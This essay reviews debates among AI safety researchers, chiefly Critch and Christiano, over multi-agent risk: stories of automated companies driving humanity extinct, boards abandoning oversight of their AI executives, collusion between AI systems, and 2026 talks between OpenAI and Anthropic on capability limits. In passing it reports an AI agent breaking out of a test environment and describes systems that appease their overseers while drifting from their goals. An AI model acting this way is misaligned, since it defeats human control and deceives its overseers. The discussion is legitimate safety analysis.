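The commenter who said that the community leans towards mistake theory gave Critch a better candidate for the missing link than fear of manipulation. The commenter added that conflict theory is also an emotional defence, because it spares people the thought that those who hurt them may be suffering and have understandable reasons. Three years earlier, *Blind spot* (2018) had made a similar complaint about rationalists, accusing the blogger Scott Alexander and like-minded people of disliking political conflict, denying its importance and occasionally denying that it exists.

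People who doubt that conflicts are real will study them badly and also stay out of them, so this explanation could cover both activities. However, it predicts a fairly specific gap. A mistake theorist can study bargaining failures, since a better agreement would help everyone, but is more likely to overlook fights in which one side gains by making the other lose. Christiano's list of the community's work, which includes protocols and bargaining solutions, fits that prediction. But Christiano also shows that a person can focus on shared gains by choice.

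One commenter thought competition was very important but worked on alignment because they had "nothing intelligent to say" about competition. That is ordinary specialisation, although a community that lacked skill at thinking about power would also produce many people who said this. Another commenter argued that the outcome still depended on whether the first project to reach superhuman AI was aligned, however well people handled the politics. Anyone who believes that has a reason to put alignment first even if they have no aversion to politics. To change their priorities, Critch would first have to persuade them that the forecast is wrong.

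### The charge in light of later work

Hammond and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) mostly studies conflict. It distinguishes miscoordination, in which agents with the same goals fail to act together, from conflict between agents with different goals, and from collusion, in which AI systems cooperate in ways that people don't want. Collusion complicates Christiano's preference for shared gains, because an agreement that benefits every AI system involved may harm people who aren't part of it. The report supports Critch's view that the subject needed more work, but it is weak evidence about LessWrong because its many contributors come from a much wider range of institutions. The number of contributors also makes it harder to call the study of conflict a blind spot in AI safety today.

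Research on how AI could concentrate power is closer to the topic of shifting power. According to *Extreme power concentration*, automation would be the main cause. Rulers have historically needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers who could refuse orders and officials who could stall. AI systems that replaced them might be far more loyal. Automation also lets capital replace labour, and since fewer people own capital, control over the work passes to a smaller group. A decisive lead in AI research would strengthen the effect, but automation alone shifts power even in a multipolar world. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Rose Hadshar adds that people who become extremely rich from AI could use their wealth to gain other kinds of power.

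Anyone who tries to prevent such concentration is trying to change the balance of power, so the work counts as Y. But supporters of Alder and Birch could both favour it without agreeing on a winner, so Christiano's complaint about people "eager to get started on the fighting" hardly applies. The research supports the claim that the community had neglected this side of the subject, and the memo *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* still lists human power concentration among neglected areas. But the research also suggests that any aversion was weak enough for some people to overcome.

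Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, thinks much of the aversion remains. Commenters on his talk *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* disputed his claim that the left-leaning wing of AI safety is unconcerned about concentrated power. One pointed out that left-wing critics of technology companies worry about it a great deal, but conceded that almost none of them belong to AI safety.

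His harshest criticism is in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026). He argues that alignment researchers helped OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic race ahead, and that the community failed to stop this because its members feared criticising powerful people and followed mistake-theory norms. He includes himself. He found that he had once voted strongly against a post on the lack of criticism of AI companies, he thinks because he was scared of alienating OpenAI. This is first-hand evidence of reluctance to shift power, though it comes from one person.

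Parts of Ngo's history also bear on studying conflict. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and told his new colleagues to take large language models more seriously. In 2020, he and a colleague started work on DeepMind's first large language model. His choice resembles the one facing the researcher who must decide whether to help Alder. Ngo recalls people arguing that language models were a safer route to advanced AI than DeepMind's existing approach. As he reports it, that argument didn't cover how a closer race would change either company's behaviour.

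Ngo also suspects that the people who launched ChatGPT reasoned that somebody else would release a similar product if they didn't. The most likely rivals were other researchers who said they were motivated by alignment and reasoned the same way. He calls this a "colossal coordination failure", although he doesn't clearly remember how the team justified the launch. If his guess is right, it favours Critch over Christiano, because people from a community that wrote a good deal about conflict handled their own conflict badly.

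Ngo also challenges Christiano's claim that the community does little to shift power. In *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*, he says that some parts of the community gained a lot of power while mostly working against the community's plan to advance alignment faster than AI's general abilities. Those parts changed the balance of power, even if they seldom discussed it. A commenter explained the plan's failure more simply, saying that it was much easier to make AI more capable than to align it, and that warnings about advanced AI were bound to make some people race to build it.

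*Did the alignment community underestimate its power?* (2026) objects that the community may have lacked the power to do better. It lists six struggles at OpenAI, including the failed attempt to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, and counts only two as victories for people concerned about safety. Critch's second comparison needs a test of political skill, and this count is a crude one. But people can also lose such struggles because they have less money or fewer allies.

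*Pragmatisation* (2026) agrees that the field was politically naive and goes further than Ngo towards shifting power. It recommends working with governments, investors and insurers, and learning from people who have regulated catastrophic risks in the nuclear and biotechnology industries.

In a note on *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo says rationalists and effective altruists are averse to thinking about how incentives and power skew their own judgement, a weakness that neither X nor Y quite covers. He had a personal grievance, since a research organisation had just withdrawn a job offer over his public political opinions, but he says he had made the same mistake when he accepted the offer.

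Ngo wants people to demand honest public conversations about what happened, and to use them to decide whom to work for and fund. That would help if different people in the same jobs would have acted differently, but in the stories Critch published in March 2021, replacing the people makes little difference.

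## Critch's stories of catastrophe and whether aligned AI would prevent them

Several readers of Critch's March 2021 stories replied that the AI systems in them were simply misaligned. If these readers are right, single/single alignment would prevent even the disasters Critch chose to make his case, and it may be reasonable to give multi/multi questions less attention.

### A process that doesn't depend on who carries it out

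Critch says the stories share a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, which tends to reach the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps. His everyday example in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different moments. It may be easier to persuade the whole group not to go than to persuade one member. Critch thinks that, similarly, aligning or shutting down one company's AI system could be harder and less useful than changing the conditions under which all the companies compete.

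Critch suggests that a robust process usually has a control loop, feedback that corrects departures from its course. In a market, for example, slow producers lose business to fast ones. Such processes can also be good for people. He endorses a proposal for market-like competition to supply AI regulation, which could help the rules keep pace with the technology.

### The Production Web

In the main story, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing companies use it to build software assistants that study a firm's cash flow and working relationships and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do almost all of their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind.

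Automated companies close deals faster, so they increasingly trade with one another. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities form a group with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, and eventually the group needs nothing from outside companies. One member then develops an assistant that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the workers at most of these companies, and the workers receive generous retirement packages.

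Because human-run banks are too slow for them, the companies switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without records to audit. Meanwhile people enjoy plentiful cheap goods, which makes an antitrust case very hard to bring because the legal test is harm to consumers. Even the companies' board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the companies' well-defended facilities and can't stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need, gradually run out, and humanity dies out.

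Critch retells the story with different agents taking different steps.

| | Version 1a | Version 1b | Version 1c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that software takes over first | Management | Engineering | Management |
| Banks | Too slow, so the companies stop using them | As in 1a | Some automate themselves and keep the business |
| Governments | Can't follow what the companies do | As in 1a | Demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom and the others relax theirs or lose influence |
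| Outcome | Extinction | Extinction | Extinction |

In all three versions, competition to produce moves the world towards more automation and less human control. If this competition explains the extinction, one remedy is to reduce the pressure to produce and find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. Critch accepts that one could also explain the extinction by listing what each agent did, and the remedy would then be to give every agent a strong preference for human survival. He considers both remedies valuable and "arguably necessary".

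Critch's versions of the story describe several routes to the same end, but they don't show that a real economy would follow any of them. One commenter, who recommends the post to everyone he mentors, still objected that it assumes businesses always adopt the most efficient method. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can rebel.

In Flash War, a faster story, two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other if it detects an attack. One country's system malfunctions and falsely reports an attack. Everyone dies, whether machines retaliate automatically or people retaliate in response to the report.

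### Why would an aligned company ruin its shareholders?

Christiano asked at what point a company aligned with its shareholders starts using its resources against them. He argued that such a company would also automate, join the network of trades and produce as efficiently as it could. But production is a means, and the shareholders would still decide what to do with the proceeds. If food and oxygen ran short, their AI systems would work as hard to secure them as they had worked to build factories. An aligned chief executive would also warn the board that the company was heading for an outcome that neither its owners nor its AI systems wanted.

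One commenter questioned whether companies aim to benefit shareholders even today. Companies try to raise their share price, but shareholders care about many other things too, so an AI system that faithfully pursued a high share price could harm them. However, most shareholders would presumably object to dying, and a system that ignored that objection would be misaligned with them.

Kosoy likewise thought that the systems in the stories had failed their own users, but agreed that AI systems with different users might get stuck in an outcome bad for all of them, and that better design might prevent this. Kosoy argued, however, that people who had solved single/single alignment could ask their AI systems to design more cooperative successors. The systems would also have a reason to change themselves if they thought there was even a small chance that the others would do the same.

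Carl Shulman, another researcher who writes about the long-term effects of AI, argued that governments could prevent such catastrophes. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion and China over $14 trillion, in a world economy that he put at over $130 trillion. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than extinction, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. Shulman argued that if their AI advisers were aligned well enough not to lie about the danger, leaders would learn that they were about to die along with everybody else. He thought these powers were few enough to reach a bargain, and rich enough to accept large costs and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. He allowed that this could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the great powers before anyone could block them.

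Shulman's argument depends on AI advisers being competent as well as honest. One commenter described a variant of Flash War in which governments overestimate how well their AI systems understand military strategy. The systems sincerely recommend hair-trigger threats, the leaders agree, and the war moves too fast for anyone to intervene. Shulman replied that if AI were powerful enough for leaders to hand it such decisions, it should be able to forecast the risk. The commenter answered that leaders might trust a system with strategy because it had done well at other things, and that finding out whether it deserved that trust might require research on cooperation between AI systems. This variant challenges Shulman's objection better than the Production Web does, because every AI system in it is trying to do what its owner wants.

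### Boards that stop checking

Critch replied to Christiano with a more detailed account of the companies. At first, each automated chief executive meets its board regularly so that the directors can correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board increasingly tells the chief executive to act without them. The system may warn that its decisions will drift from what the directors want, but they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement. Critch suggested that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, might be one reason.

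Critch called this a bargaining failure, in which actors end up with an outcome they all like less than one they could have agreed on, and admitted that he should have used the term in the stories. Christiano still called the chief executive misaligned. He considered a system that keeps its board satisfied from day to day while moving further from what the board really wants to be a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent.

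Part of the disagreement was over the word. Christiano spoke of systems as aligned or misaligned, while Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree and thought it dangerous to round a number close to 1 up to 1. He repeated his earlier point about how small risks multiply over a million operations, this time with a figure of 0.9999:

0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ e^−100,

which is about 4 divided by 10^44.

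This is the chance that a million independent decisions all go right if each has a 0.01% chance of going wrong. It makes catastrophe nearly certain only if a single mistake is fatal and nobody can undo it. There would be about 100 mistakes on average. If people or other AI systems caught and reversed 99% of them, about one would remain, and the chance of none remaining would be about 37%. If they caught 99.99%, that chance would be about 99%. Most mistakes in a business are far from fatal, and some cancel out. Critch considered whether nearly aligned systems would tend to correct themselves, but doubted that this would work for many of them.

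Small errors accumulate dangerously if something keeps pushing them in one direction and nobody corrects them. In Critch's story, competition pushes them in one direction, and the boards give up the meetings at which they would have made corrections. The story therefore supports his conclusion better than the arithmetic does. One commenter suggested that the dispute came down to how much work a check-in would take. If one team could do it successfully in a couple of days, the system was only slightly misaligned to begin with. If it took a large fraction of the effort spent training the system, Christiano's description was the better one.

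Christiano also noticed a tension between Critch's earlier claim that reliability dominates companies' decisions about when to release AI and the Production Web, where companies knowingly choose less reliable systems because those systems are faster. Critch answered that companies care about passing a reliability threshold, which they will set at whatever level protects each owner's competitive position. This makes his view consistent, but it also means accepting Nisan's objection to the 2020 ratings, that commercial pressure might leave alignment well short of what humanity needs.

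### How quickly would the careless win?

Christiano thought that even if companies that ignored human welfare did have an advantage, it would take effect far too slowly to matter. He imagined an economy in which people save 99% of their income on average and one person saves 95%. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he said, that person's share of it will have fallen by about half.

A simple model gives a smaller loss. Suppose that wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income saved. While average wealth grows 10,000-fold, the smaller saver's grows 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900-fold, and the share of the economy is multiplied by

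10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69.

Either way, the loss of share is slow. Someone who saved just 50% would keep about 1% of their original share but would still be about 105 times richer. That wealth might not protect them if much richer buyers wanted the same farmland, so shares still matter. But Christiano thought that keeping people safe and comfortable would take very little of such an economy's income. He noted that taxes already move far more than this from high savers to low savers, and that people could lose their property much faster through war or insecure property rights than through differences in saving.

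Critch's case for faster displacement requires careless companies to grow faster for some reason other than saving more. Suppose that human oversight holds one company to 5% growth a year while a rival without it grows at 10%. If they start at the same size, the supervised company will be about a tenth of its rival's size after 50 years. Critch agreed that supporting humans would cost little in the long run and said he was worried about an early advantage of this kind. But he would have to show that oversight slows growth that much even when aligned AI systems can do most of the overseeing.

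Critch tried to supply a mechanism by imagining two rival cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. A group within A comes to care only about efficiency and makes A more productive. The change is too subtle to alarm the leaders of either culture, and by the time A threatens to dominate B, A's leaders can no longer control the group. B then copies the group to keep up. Critch also drew on the writer Wei Dai's suggestion that groups with uniform values might coordinate better than groups with mixed values. The efficiency-minded parts of A and B might therefore cooperate more easily with each other than the two cultures as a whole.

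Christiano asked why the efficient group gained more influence, given that people who care about human flourishing can also invest. He also asked for an example of American and Chinese manufacturers cooperating better than their governments. A manufacturer that freely shared its methods with foreign rivals would lose to one that charged for them. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained, but companies that cared about people could make the same agreement. Critch planned to address the confusion in another post. Christiano made the stronger argument about the speed of displacement.

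### Two failures at once

In a reply to Shulman, Critch estimated at least a 10% chance of a race to the bottom this century in which two or more cultures gradually give up control over their technology until humanity dies out against its will. He gave at most about a 3% chance to one AI-enabled actor taking over the world. He said both figures had fallen over the previous three years because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss such outcomes and governments were pressing to regulate the industry.

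The two estimates show why Critch cared more about multipolar futures, but they don't establish which research would help. Shulman also thought a disaster could well involve software from more than one company or country. But he expected competition to cause harm mainly by leading people to give badly aligned systems too much freedom, and he thought reasonably good alignment would remove most of the risk.

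Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised the post for a newsletter, found a position that both sides could largely accept. He compared the Production Web with a similar story that Christiano posted a week later, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. Critch presented the disaster as a failure of coordination, and Christiano as a failure of alignment. Shah thought, and Critch agreed, that each story would become implausible if either failure were removed or made much less severe.

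Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI systems are badly aligned and, if they are, a 50% chance that rivals fail to coordinate in time. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, and halving either number cuts it to 10%. A sensible researcher would work on whichever number is easier to reduce. Shah guessed that this was the chance of misalignment, at least for technical research, though he thought a person's own interests should usually matter more in choosing what to work on. A community could therefore put most of its effort into alignment without being biased, though it couldn't dismiss coordination.

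### Later versions of the worry

In October 2024, Critch explained his move into medical AI in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. He feared extinction through what he called industrial dehumanization, in which an economy that no longer needs people gradually stops providing for them. Medicine appealed to him partly because it is an industry that exists to care for people. This is the same danger as in the Production Web, but his remedy is more commercial than the research on bargaining he recommended in 2021.

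*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Krueger and others, similarly argues that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they depended on people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. As AI replaces human contributions, that dependence weakens, and people could lose influence without any AI system seizing power. This is a possible answer to Christiano's point about taxes, since a government that raised most of its revenue from automated companies would have less reason to redistribute it to citizens who no longer produced much.

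Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on controlling AI systems, replied on LessWrong that he doubted this would happen if people solved single/single alignment with little added expense or delay. That condition matters because Critch's boards have a method for keeping their systems aligned but abandon it to move faster. Greenblatt also pointed to Christiano's and Kosoy's replies to Critch.

### OpenAI and Anthropic discuss a limit

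Two of the leading AI companies are now attempting the kind of bargain that Critch's boards never reach. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want AI companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They argue that shared rules would keep cautious companies from being left behind, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. In September, OpenAI suspended training and testing of its strongest models after an AI agent broke out of a test environment, and said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

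Earlier in November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested basing common limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. He also published OpenAI's figures. He acknowledged that they would help competitors but thought shared safety measures were more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

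Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's equivalent figures and offered to collaborate, but he thought the measure had serious drawbacks as a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan compared two OpenAI models to show the problem. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 137 on a general measure of capability, while o3 scores 149, so a limit on prediction would have stopped the weaker model first. Companies could also worsen a model's prediction score without making it less capable, or respond to the limit by doing more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour.

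Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much such a cap on perplexity would slow progress. Among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved about 52% as fast as the best models, with a plausible range of 35–75%. If the same held for the leading companies' models, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov wasn't sure it would hold, especially since a cap would give companies more reason to improve their models in other ways.

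Shulman expected powerful actors to see the danger and start talking, and so far they have. The talks also support Critch, because both companies want a shared limit and still have none. OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Kaplan's objections are largely technical, so research on measuring capability could make an agreement easier, much as Critch hoped technical work would. But the companies are negotiating partly because they can't yet rely on alignment. Kaplan says uncertainty about alignment is the reason to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, which fits Shah's view that the danger requires both failures.

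Competition can also spread safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic, which he runs, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practices. If he is right, this is a RAAP that protects people, though the evidence is his own account of his own company. He also accepts that commercial competition creates a race to the bottom.

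Critch's remark about antitrust law has proved relevant. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some useful forms of coordination between AI companies are "legally challenging" and need government support. In November he outlined legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Such a law would also bind companies that refused a voluntary agreement, but rivals in countries without a similar law could carry on as before.
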